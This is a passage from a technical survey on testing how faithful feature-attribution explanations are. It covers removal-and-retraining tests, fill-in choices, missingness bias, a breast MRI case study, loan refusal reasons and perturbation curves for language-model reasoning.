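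Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and both are equally common. Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest leaves a grey patch where the object was. The patch's position reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit. The patch is plainly visible, so the third term is 0, and the remaining background adds nothing. The total is 1 bit, so a retrained network can reach 100% accuracy with the object gone. The attribution therefore gets the worst possible ROAR score even though it identified the object correctly. If the fill-in matched the background perfectly, the third term would be 1 bit and accuracy would fall to 50%.

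Rong and colleagues therefore replace the constant colour with noisy linear imputation, a fill-in that is harder to detect. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours have a value of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 4/6 × 0.6 + 4/12 × 0.3 = 0.5. When some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It also adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages. A detector network found constant-coloured pixels almost without error, but made far more mistakes with this fill-in.

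### Agreement between the two orders

Rong and colleagues tested the new fill-in by ranking eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. They removed either the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) or the least relevant first (LeRF), with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlations between the results.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
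| MoRF and LeRF, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| MoRF with and without retraining | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| LeRF with and without retraining | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill-in, retraining barely changed the rankings, so they recommend skipping it. They call the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). Because ROAD uses the original model, it also avoids the main objection to ROAR. The first version of their paper, *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), reports that testing one attribution method took 43 seconds with ROAD and 100 minutes with ROAR. The final version gives 33 seconds and 65 minutes. In both versions, ROAD takes less than 1% of ROAR's time.

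Wang and Wang object to checking a deletion test on a few well-known attribution methods, and their objection applies here. The main figure on consistency shows only four methods, all based on integrated gradients. The four others included in the correlations are all based on guided backpropagation. Agreement among these eight closely related methods is limited evidence, because Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of more than 15 methods still depended heavily on how the removed features were filled in.

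The improvement also didn't fully carry over to larger photographs. On Food-101, the correlation between the two orders without retraining fell from 0.32 with a constant colour to −0.03 with the new fill-in. Rong and colleagues note that the curves on this dataset are very close together, so small differences can change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since one method may be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels.

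### Negative scores and blurred heatmaps

Cai and colleagues reproduced ROAR's surprising result in 2025 and offered an explanation. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with the most negative scores stay longest. These often lie on the object itself. For example, part of a handwritten 7 looks like a 1, so it may get a negative score as evidence for the wrong digit. In images of a 1, the same stroke gets a positive score, so ROAR removes it. The stroke then remains mostly in images of a 7, and a retrained network can use it to recognise them.

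The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks when only 10% of the pixels remain.

| Dataset | Random 10% | Lowest-scored 10% (ROAR) | Highest-scored 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.62 | 97.02 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 79.54 | 83.86 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 60.19 | 60.66 | 71.99 |

Integrated gradients, which produced the scores, is worse than random on all three datasets by ROAR's standard, but the pixels it ranks highest are clearly more useful than random ones. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they squared the scores before ranking, so that only their size mattered, all three basic methods did slightly better than random.

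Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them. But the shape of the kept area can reveal the class too, and here that makes an attribution look better than it is. They also take it as a good sign that integrated gradients wins, as theory leads them to expect. But integrated gradients uses the same fill-in as the test, which gives it an advantage.

A faster substitute for full retraining starts from the original network and retrains only its final layer. With 10% of the training images and 10% of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster. It also keeps the tested model closer to the original, since the earlier layers stay the same. In this test on ImageNet, integrated gradients did well on ResNet-50 but was almost indistinguishable from random on a transformer network, in both removal orders.

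In the 2026 revision of their paper, Song and colleagues show that both ROAR and ROAD give better scores to blurry heatmaps. They blurred the heatmaps before ranking the pixels. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add any information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

This is probably because blurred heatmaps remove compact areas, while scattered holes leave many neighbouring pixels that reveal what is missing. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28.15% after losing a random rectangle of the same total size, even though neither choice of pixels depended on the model.

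Methods with compact heatmaps therefore beat a random-pixel baseline more easily than methods with scattered heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, which may explain some of these two methods' large lead. Song and colleagues advise reporting the ROAR score together with a measure of how much neighbouring scores in the heatmap differ. The second measure alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between heatmaps. Adding a random rectangle as a second baseline would also help.

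### One surrogate for every removal

ROAR requires training new networks for each attribution method and removal level. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) instead train one extra network, called a surrogate, on inputs with randomly chosen features missing, much as Hase and colleagues did for text. The random masks are unrelated to the class, so the surrogate can't learn to predict the class from their shape.

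The tester then keeps the top n% of features in each test input, for n from 0 to 100, and records the log probability that the surrogate assigns to the true label. Plotting the average against n gives an inclusion curve, and a larger area under it is better.

The logarithm changes which explanations score well. Jethani and colleagues imagine a hospital note that gives a patient a 55% chance of readmission. Hiding the word "denies" in "denies chest pain" raises the estimate to 80%. An ordinary insertion test would give a higher score to an explanation that leaves the word out, because the probability of the predicted outcome goes up. But if 55% of such patients do return, the average log-probability of the true outcome falls from −0.69 with the full note to 0.55 × ln 0.80 + 0.45 × ln 0.20 = −0.85 without the word. Explanations that preserve the model's uncertainty therefore score better on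 the inclusion curve.

This protection fails if the attribution method is given the true label. It could hide "denies" only for patients who did return, and hide evidence for readmission in the notes of those who didn't. If the surrogate always gave the true outcome a probability of 80%, the average log-probability would be ln 0.80 = −0.22, better than with the full note. Jethani and colleagues call this label leakage, and found it with popular attribution methods on clinical data. Testers should therefore explain the predicted class instead of the true one.

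The surrogate estimates how likely each label is given the visible features, so the test mainly measures whether an attribution finds informative features in the data. Like ROAR, the test doesn't evaluate the original model. To test a particular model, one could train the surrogate to reproduce that model's outputs instead of the labels.

ROAR required 450 training runs for each of Hooker and colleagues' three datasets, while one surrogate can score any number of attribution methods at every removal level. However, the surrogate has to handle every possible mask. If its training masks are mostly scattered pixels, an image with a solid hole over an object may still be out of distribution.

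### Training with one patch missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid this by removing only one patch at a time. They fine-tune the original network on ImageNet with one random patch missing from half of the images. Then, for each of 16 patches, they measure how much removing it lowers the logit of the target class. The in-domain single deletion score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch, averaged over images.

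In the four-feature example, removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An attribution that ranks the features correctly scores 1, and one that swaps the first two scores 0.8. If feature 1 or feature 2 alone is enough to produce the output, no single removal changes it, so the score is undefined. Hesse and colleagues accept that their test ignores combinations of patches, and argue that any explanation has to simplify the model somewhere.

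The tested model is a modified copy of the original, so its similarity to the original was checked. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. The two versions' probabilities for the target class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and a different network, VGG-16. On images missing the patch whose removal does the most damage, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, so the extra training made such images more familiar to the model.

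This training takes about seven hours for ResNet-50, and each image then needs 17 model calls. It lets the tester compare all attribution methods on the same model, using inputs that resemble its training data. The benefit for ranking methods is modest, since the rankings with and without the extra training had a correlation of 0.89. But the training did change the leaders, from methods such as Grad-CAM to a version of integrated gradients.

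Scores can also be compared between models, because they depend on the order of the drops and not on the model's confidence. The best general-purpose method scored 0.25 on ResNet-50, while BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, scored 0.797 with its own attributions. BagNet-33 adds up evidence from small parts of the image, so a test that removes one patch at a time suits it unusually well. It also changed more than the other networks during the extra training, gaining over four percentage points in accuracy.

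Hesse and colleagues found that, among the strongest methods, signed scores usually did better than absolute ones, whereas the deletion curve favoured absolute scores. The difference may come from how much of the image is missing. An attribution computed on the intact image can still hold when one patch is missing, but it may no longer hold once most of the image is gone. When they recomputed the attribution after every removal, signed versions of integrated gradients did best on the deletion curve too.

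## How far the verdict depends on the protocol: a breast MRI study

The fill-in, the removal order and the stopping point can each change an attribution's score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) varied all three on one classifier, which labels MRI scans of a single breast as no lesion, benign or malignant. The classifier is a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them.

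The study compared seven attribution methods on 116 test scans. Two use only the transformer's attention weights. The other five use the gradients of a chosen class: Grad-CAM, its variant HiResCAM, and three methods that combine gradients with attention weights (Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout). Each step removed 5% of the patches, so a full curve takes 21 model calls.

### Four ways to remove a patch

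The study removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with a replacement value: black, white, or the lowest intensity in the scan. The black and white values were both outside the range of the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, uses no fill-in and instead stops information in the removed patch from reaching the other patches. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

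| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The best method beats random order by only 0.009 when removed patches are filled with black, compared with 0.176 under attention masking. Black patches probably ruin the prediction almost immediately. Random removal with black scores 0.355, close to the average probability of one third that a three-class model would give each class if it ignored the image. As Blücher and colleagues pointed out, even a perfect ranking can do little better than random with a fill-in this crude.

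With the scan's minimum as the fixed intensity, the best method beats random by 0.153, nearly as much as with attention masking. With white, it beats random by 0.077. Poolpol and colleagues say that fixed intensities leave the methods close to random, but of these three intensities that is true only of black. The minimum may work well because MRI scans contain a lot of dark background, so a dark patch is not unusual.

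They also conclude that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but their deletion scores are weak evidence for this. The order in the table is the same in every column except for the top two methods, whose scores are never more than 0.010 apart and have overlapping confidence intervals. GMAR may be another exception, but the paper gives two different scores for it with attention masking, 0.412 and about 0.445. Only the second would put it behind HiResCAM, which it ranks ahead of with the other fill-ins.

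### Stopping after 30% of the patches

With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tie on deletion, where lower is better, with an area of 0.336 under the whole curve. Rollout scores better over the first 30% (0.110 against 0.117), and Grad-CAM scores better over the remaining 70% (0.219 against 0.226). On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM leads over both the whole curve (0.637 against 0.621) and the first 30% (0.172 against 0.167).

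Stopping at 30% takes seven model calls instead of 21 and still separates these two methods from the rest. The next best deletion score over the first 30% is HiResCAM's 0.133, and random order scores 0.173. But the study doesn't show that stopping early changes the winner. The 95% confidence intervals for the top two, 0.103 to 0.118 and 0.108 to 0.127, overlap. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both methods explained the same scans and some scans score high whatever the method. Analysing the difference between the two methods on each scan would be a better test.

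The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that an explanation should reflect the model whether or not its predictions are correct, but add that the ranking may not carry over to stronger models. A weak classifier also makes the test harder to interpret. Over the first 30% of random removals, the average output was only about 0.58, so the curves had little room to fall before reaching one third. And for the roughly 50 scans that the model got wrong, the tester must choose whether to plot the probability of the predicted class or the true class. Poolpol and colleagues note that this choice can affect the results, but don't say which class they used.

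### Explaining one class or all of them

The two methods that use only attention weights give the same heatmap for every class, so comparing them with class-specific methods is unfair. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged each gradient-based method's heatmaps over the three classes. This worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475 and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. The simplest attention method, which uses the weights in the last layer, scored 0.407.

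They infer that the class-specific methods do better partly because these methods are given the class to explain. The conversion may exaggerate this effect, because it also replaced gradients with their absolute values, which mixes evidence for a class with evidence against it.

### Why a fill-in favours particular methods

Even in a linear model, the fill-in can determine which attribution method scores best. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so the best deletion order starts with x₂. If the fill-in instead lowers each feature by 1, the output falls by 3 for x₁ and by 1 for x₂, so the best order starts with x₁. Gradients multiplied by the input give the first order, and plain gradients give the second.

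Picard and colleagues prove results of this kind for linear models in general. Integrated gradients, RISE, occlusion and gradients multiplied by the input get the best deletion scores when the fill-in is zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, do best with added random noise. The choice of fill-in therefore partly determines which method scores best, even when the model has no interactions and unfamiliar inputs are not a problem.

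On a ResNet50 network, they tried 11 fill-ins, including noise, constant colours, shuffled pixels and images that kept only some of the original's spatial frequencies. The deletion rankings changed a lot from one fill-in to another, while the insertion rankings stayed fairly stable. They don't find this stability reassuring, because insertion starts from an image unlike those the network was trained on, and so favours whichever method makes it resemble them in the fewest steps. They also tested Blücher and colleagues' symmetric relevance gain with more attribution methods and more fill-ins, and found that it didn't fully remove the dependence on the fill-in.

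Realistic fill-ins can restore the evidence that deletion is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the snow is deleted, a generative model will fill the gap with more snow. They propose using a fill-in made for each network, an image optimised so that the inputs to the network's last layer are all zero. It removed more information than the standard fill-ins while staying closer to the training data. These are good properties, but they don't show that the resulting rankings are more accurate.

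The fill-in can also change the attributions themselves, because many methods compare the input with a reference. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a 2026 study of flood detection in radar images, notes that a constant reference gives low scores to regions that already match it, even if those regions are important. Open water usually looks dark in radar images, so a black reference could give low scores to the pixels that show the flood.

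In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter et al. (2026) treat every deletion or insertion score as dependent on its protocol and use the scores only as supporting evidence.

### Missingness bias

Masking can push a model towards one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain-scan classifier that increasingly predicts "healthy" as more of the image is blacked out, even when the tumour is still visible. Because of this missingness bias, a deletion curve that tracks the probability of "tumour" on a tumour scan will fall quickly in almost any removal order, while one that tracks "healthy" on a healthy scan will stay high.

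They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs, q, and on intact ones, p:

missingness bias = Σ q(c) × ln[q(c) / p(c)], summed over the classes c

If a model predicts "tumour" for 50% of intact scans but 20% of masked ones, the bias is 0.2 × ln 0.4 + 0.8 × ln 1.6 = 0.19. The bias is zero when the frequencies match.

Random masking sometimes covers the tumour, which makes "healthy" a reasonable answer, but the measure still counts it as bias. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by showing that the shift persists when they leave the central patches, where tumours are most likely, unmasked. The measure also misses errors that cancel out, such as ten scans changing from "healthy" to "tumour" while ten others change from "tumour" to "healthy".

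Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits z to Wz + b. They choose the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the intact one. With two classes, they fit only six numbers. Because the bias from masking depends on how much of the input is missing, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction removed.

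On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model or changing it to accept missing features, although retraining did better on the brain scans. On two of the tabular datasets, XGBoost, a decision-tree program that can handle missing values, became more biased when Sridhar and colleagues used that ability. Missing features can therefore bias a model even when nothing replaces them, which is a reason for some caution about attention masking.

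LIME and SHAP explanations also had better sufficiency scores on the corrected model. This is weak evidence that the explanations improved, because the correction trains the model to keep its original prediction on masked inputs. That training could improve the sufficiency score of any ranking, including a random one.

The correction may matter less for comparing attributions than you would expect from the size of the bias. If a model has a single logit and W is positive, then at each step the correction applies the same increasing function to every attribution's output, so it preserves their order. It can change which of two attributions has the smaller deletion area only if their curves cross.

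### Testing whether the scores are reliable

Researchers can't check a faithfulness score against the truth, but they can check whether it is consistent. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed three such checks from psychological testing. They treated each image as an examiner who grades several attribution methods, and asked:

- whether different images rank the methods in the same order;
- whether images that give one method a high score also give the others high scores;
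- whether different faithfulness measures agree about the same heatmaps.

They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. They measured AOPC in both removal orders and the correlation between a pixel's score and the drop from removing that pixel alone. They found that these measures varied widely between images, depended on details such as the fill-in, and did not all capture the same notion of faithfulness.

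The first check used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking of the methods is the same on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. A low alpha is a serious problem for anyone judging a single heatmap, but less so for a benchmark. If method A beats method B on 600 of 1,000 images, the ranking varies a lot from image to image, but the result is still more than six standard errors from an even split.

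*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses the first two checks, on the principle that a measure can't be valid unless it is reliable. But the second check seems too strict, because a gradient method and a masking method can fail on different images, and a valid measure should then give them different scores.

Gevaert and colleagues extended the checks to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, with 256 images from each. Most measures correlated only weakly with one another, and the results changed with the dataset. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which takes less compute, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but DeepLIFT did better on most of MNIST's images of handwritten digits. The researchers recommend testing attribution methods on the data people will apply them to.

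Gevaert and colleagues' results on fill-ins look more encouraging than Picard and colleagues'. Deletion scores on ImageNet with constant-colour, blur and noise fill-ins had correlations of 0.69 to 0.87 with each other. But Gevaert and colleagues computed these correlations across images, separately for each attribution method, and then averaged them, so they don't measure whether the fill-ins rank the methods in the same order. If a new fill-in worsens all of method A's scores by 0.1 and leaves method B's unchanged, both correlations are still 1, but B may now beat A. The two studies can therefore both be right. Gevaert and colleagues also stop at 15% of the pixels, which limits how much the fill-in can matter.

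They suggest a pilot study on a few images to choose measures with a high alpha that don't duplicate each other. This would remove noisy measures but not biased ones, since a measure that always ranked the blurriest heatmap best could have a very high alpha.

### Choosing between contradictory explanations

In an example from *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients counts it as evidence for it.

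They object to choosing between such explanations by altering the input, because this favours attribution methods that also alter the input, such as LIME. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar problem with checking that the scores add up to the change in the model's output, since methods designed to meet this rule pass automatically.

Rawal and colleagues' alternative, AXE, never runs the model on an altered input. It takes the top n features in an explanation, finds the k people in the dataset who are most similar to the patient on those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the patient. With n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. These scores are all multiples of 0.2, so SHAP's lead over integrated gradients appears to come from a single neighbour.

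A larger test used ten models that discriminate by race or sex but are built so that LIME and SHAP don't reveal it. AXE gave the accurate explanation a better score than the misleading ones for all ten. A measure that perturbs the most important features failed to do so for three models, and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed for seven. The models behave differently on artificial inputs, so this is a hard test for any measure that relies on such inputs, including deletion curves.

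AXE has the opposite weakness. If a model uses only feature 1, and feature 4 always has the same value as feature 1, both features select the same neighbours and get the same score. Removing them one at a time would show that the model ignores feature 4. AXE therefore tests whether the features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them.

### Disagreement without measurement error

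The reliability studies treat disagreement between measures largely as a sign that the measures are flawed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement would remain even if every measurement were perfect. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model, input and pair of explanations, each measure gives a strictly better score to a different explanation.

They prove this for three measures using a model with four features. The table shows their example, rescaled so that the model outputs 1.0 for the full input. Infidelity compares each feature's score with the drop in output from removing that feature alone, and averages the squared differences. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features.

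| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores better on one measure. The model's outputs are known exactly, so the disagreement can't come from noise or a bad fill-in. The first explanation correctly gives the effect of removing each feature alone, but its top two features are almost useless by themselves.

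Shanklin and colleagues say this happens because "faithful" means only that an explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, and a list of scores doesn't specify the claim. The claim could be that the prediction depends on the top features, that those features are enough to produce it, or that each score equals the effect of a change. To measure faithfulness, someone must choose which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight established measures in terms of these three choices.

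The proof needs only one example per pair of measures, so it doesn't show how often they disagree in practice. Because the rewritten measures are exact copies of the original formulas, comparing them can't show how much of the disagreement in real experiments comes from strange inputs. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such errors exist, and that the choice of fill-in can be either an error or legitimate.

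Both kinds of disagreement occur in the breast MRI study. Black patches and attention masking are both meant to make a patch absent, so if they disagree, at least one has failed. Stopping at 30% tests a claim about the most important patches, while tracing the whole curve tests a claim about the entire ranking, so a better way of removing patches wouldn't make those two scores agree.

### Which reasons to give a rejected applicant

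Shanklin and colleagues apply this to their case study of loan refusal notices, which must list the principal reasons for refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide among the factors the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score.

The reference applicant serves as the fill-in, and the purpose of the notice helps determine which one to use. The refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its worked example uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every measure.

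The purpose is less help when factors interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the credit history alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

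Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measured here in log-odds, rank this notice differently against an alternative that names the credit history and the missed payments. Correcting both factors in the original notice lowers the log-odds by 5.5, while correcting the two in the alternative would lower them by 7, so the alternative scores higher on comprehensiveness. The original scores higher on sufficiency, because when only the named factors keep their actual values and the lender's model is given reference values for the rest, the original accounts for 5.5 of the total 9.5 and the alternative for only 3. US rules require the reasons to be accurate but don't specify how to treat joint effects, so the lender has to decide whether to tell applicants what would help them most or which factors were enough to count against them.

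## Curves for language models that generate text

A perturbation curve can directly track the single probability that a classifier outputs. A language model generates a whole passage, which may change after each removal, so testers keep the original passage fixed and measure how likely the model is to generate it from the altered input.

### The log probability of the original answer

A language model gives each token of an answer a probability based on everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so the logarithms add up:

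log P(answer | input) = Σ log P(token | input, earlier tokens of the answer)

One model call on the altered input followed by the original answer gives the probability of every token in the answer, so the model doesn't have to generate new text.

Suppose the four features are now four sentences of a document, and removing them lowers the average log probability of a token in the answer by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Removing sentences 1 and 2 lowers it by 0.7, which makes a typical token about half as likely. An answer of ten tokens then becomes about 1,100 times less likely, and an answer of 20 tokens over a million times less likely. Because the total drop depends so heavily on the length of the answer, many testers divide it by the number of tokens.

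### Removing the top few sources

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used this quantity to test which parts of a document led a model to its answer. They treat each sentence as a source, delete the k highest-scoring sources, and measure

top-k drop = log P(answer | all sources) − log P(answer | sources without the top k)

This test takes two model calls and has the usual weaknesses of testing at a single k. For k = 1, the best possible method is to leave out each sentence in turn and find which removal causes the largest drop, but this takes 98 calls for a document with 98 sentences. ContextCite instead fits a linear model to random removals, as LIME does, and needed only 32 removals in one example with 98 sentences. So few removals are enough because a typical statement depends on only a few sources.

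Cohen-Wang and colleagues add a test that uses the sizes of the scores. They remove random sets of sources, add up the scores of the sources that remain, and check whether the answer is more probable when the sum is higher. Scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 for the four sentences would give a perfect deletion curve but fail this test, because sentence 1 alone has a higher score than the other three together, yet it contributes 0.4 and they contribute 0.6.

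*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reused the top-k drop, computed from the average log probability per token, and added a random baseline. In one comparison at k = 3, the drop was 0.107 for randomly chosen sources, 0.802 for ContextCite, 0.879 for SHAP and 0.917 for the paper's own method.

Removing a document that supports an answer may cause no drop if the model already learned the same fact in training, because the model can give the same answer without the document. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, object that removal tests can't show that an attribution method misses such a document, because the tests miss it too. This case resembles the earlier one of two interchangeable features, except that the second is in the model's weights, where the tester can't remove it.

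Trinh and colleagues compared rankings of sources before and after further training taught a model some of the facts in those sources. On Llama-3-8B, the before and after rankings from four attribution methods had an overlap of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Scores meant to show what the model relied on should change, because the retrained model relies less on sources for facts it has learned. Trinh and colleagues consider the change a failure, which is true only if the scores are meant to show which sources support the answer.

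### A curve for every step of reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought, a long series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Each step can depend on the prompt and all earlier steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that divides the prompt into S units, such as sentences, and the output into T units, mostly reasoning steps separated by blank lines. It then scores how much each unit influenced every later output unit.

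By default, AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time, measures the average log probability of each later unit, and fits a linear model to the results. With single deletions, the linear model fits exactly, so each score is the drop in a later unit's average log probability when one earlier unit is deleted.

To test a ranking, Wei and colleagues give every output unit its own curve. For output unit t, they delete the k highest-ranked earlier units and measure

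D_t(k) = average log probability of unit t's tokens with everything present − the same average with the top k units deleted

A larger area under this curve is better. Later units have more units before them, so their curves have more points. Wei and colleagues therefore convert k to a fraction of the number of earlier units before averaging the curves.

### Why the test costs more than the attribution

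Output unit t has S + t − 1 units before it: the whole prompt and t − 1 earlier output units. Deleting them one by one takes S + t − 1 model calls. The total for all T curves is

Σ (S + t − 1) = TS + T(T − 1)/2, summed over t = 1, …, T

The number of calls is always between T(S + T)/2 and T(S + T), so it grows in proportion to T(S + T). With S = 50 and T = 100, T(S + T) is 15,000 and the exact count is 5,000 + 4,950 = 9,950 calls. One more call on the unaltered text gives the starting values for all the curves.

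AttriCoT itself needs only 150 calls for the same text, plus one on the unaltered text. When it deletes step 10, a single call shows the effect on every later step. The test can't share calls like this, because each output unit has its own ranking of the earlier units and so needs its own altered texts.

Wei and colleagues reduce the number of calls in two ways. They delete at most 20% of the earlier units, which reduces the 9,950 calls to about 1,950. They also merge neighbouring steps until at most 100 remain, but this makes it impossible to identify which of the merged steps mattered. Without merging, a chain of 400 steps with the same prompt would need 99,800 calls for full curves. The limit of 100 applies separately to the reasoning and the final answer, so an output can have more than 100 units in total, though answers rarely need merging.

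### How AttriCoT scored

The main comparison covers five sets of problems and four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the areas for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The models marked R1 were trained on the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Thought Anchors is an earlier method that also deletes one unit at a time, but it measures the change in the probabilities of all possible tokens instead of only those the model generated. The last row gives the best result from asking a language model to rank the units.

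| Method | R1 Llama-8B | R1 Qwen-14B | R1 Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT, twice the deletions | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Thought Anchors, better version | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best prompted ranking | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT beats Thought Anchors by 3% to 19% here. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the two are much closer, and Thought Anchors narrowly wins on Qwen3-8B. AttriCoT has an advantage because it deletes units and measures log probabilities in the same way as the test does, so no other ranking can beat it at k = 1.

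Like any method that removes one feature at a time, AttriCoT can miss steps that repeat each other, such as a number worked out in step 5 and restated in step 9. The version with twice the deletions also removes pairs of units, but it gains less than 1% on GSM8K. With 150 units, it tests only 150 of the 11,175 possible pairs, and a linear model has no term for interactions.

The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so we can't tell how much of an area of 231 one would reach, or whether the prompted rankings beat chance.

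### Twenty groups of tokens

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attributions for models that answer questions about images. It traces one curve for the whole response instead of one for each step. The method ranks the P tokens of the image and question, divides the ranking into min(20, P) groups of about equal size, and removes one group at a time. A curve therefore takes at most 21 model calls, however long the input is. Deletion and insertion share their end points, so the two curves together take at most 40.

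The same schedule would suit chains of thought. The table compares the options for S = 50 and T = 100, leaving out the call on the unaltered text.

| Schedule | Model calls | Part of each ranking tested |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier unit, one at a time | 9,950 | All of it, in full detail |
| Wei and colleagues' 20% limit | 1,950 | The top fifth, in full detail |
| 20 groups for each output unit | 2,000 | All of it, in steps of 5% |

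With groups, compute grows in proportion to T alone. The 20% limit takes about the same compute here and is better for checking the most important steps, but it does not test the order of the rest.

Yuan and colleagues replace image regions with a blurred version and question tokens with a padding token. They convert the average log probability to a typical probability per token, then rescale each curve to between 0 and 1. They also replace each value on the deletion curve with the lowest one so far, so the curve never rises. Outputs of 1.0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0 become 1.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which lowers the area from 0.425 to 0.325 and counts as a better score. If one odd-looking input causes a brief dip, the curve stays at that low value until a later output falls below it, which improves the ranking's score.

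On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, their method VTRACE scored 0.647 on insertion and 0.178 on deletion when it ranked image and question tokens together. The runner-up, FlashTrace, scored 0.574 and 0.241. This comparison doesn't include a random ranking either, but one should have nearly equal insertion and deletion scores, because both curves use the same fill-ins. ReAGent, which replaces tokens and measures how the output changes, scored 0.382 and 0.345, so it did little better than chance.

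### Keeping the same number of words

Deleting words produces out-of-distribution text. It also makes the model redistribute its attention among the remaining words, so a fall in the output may partly reflect this redistribution.

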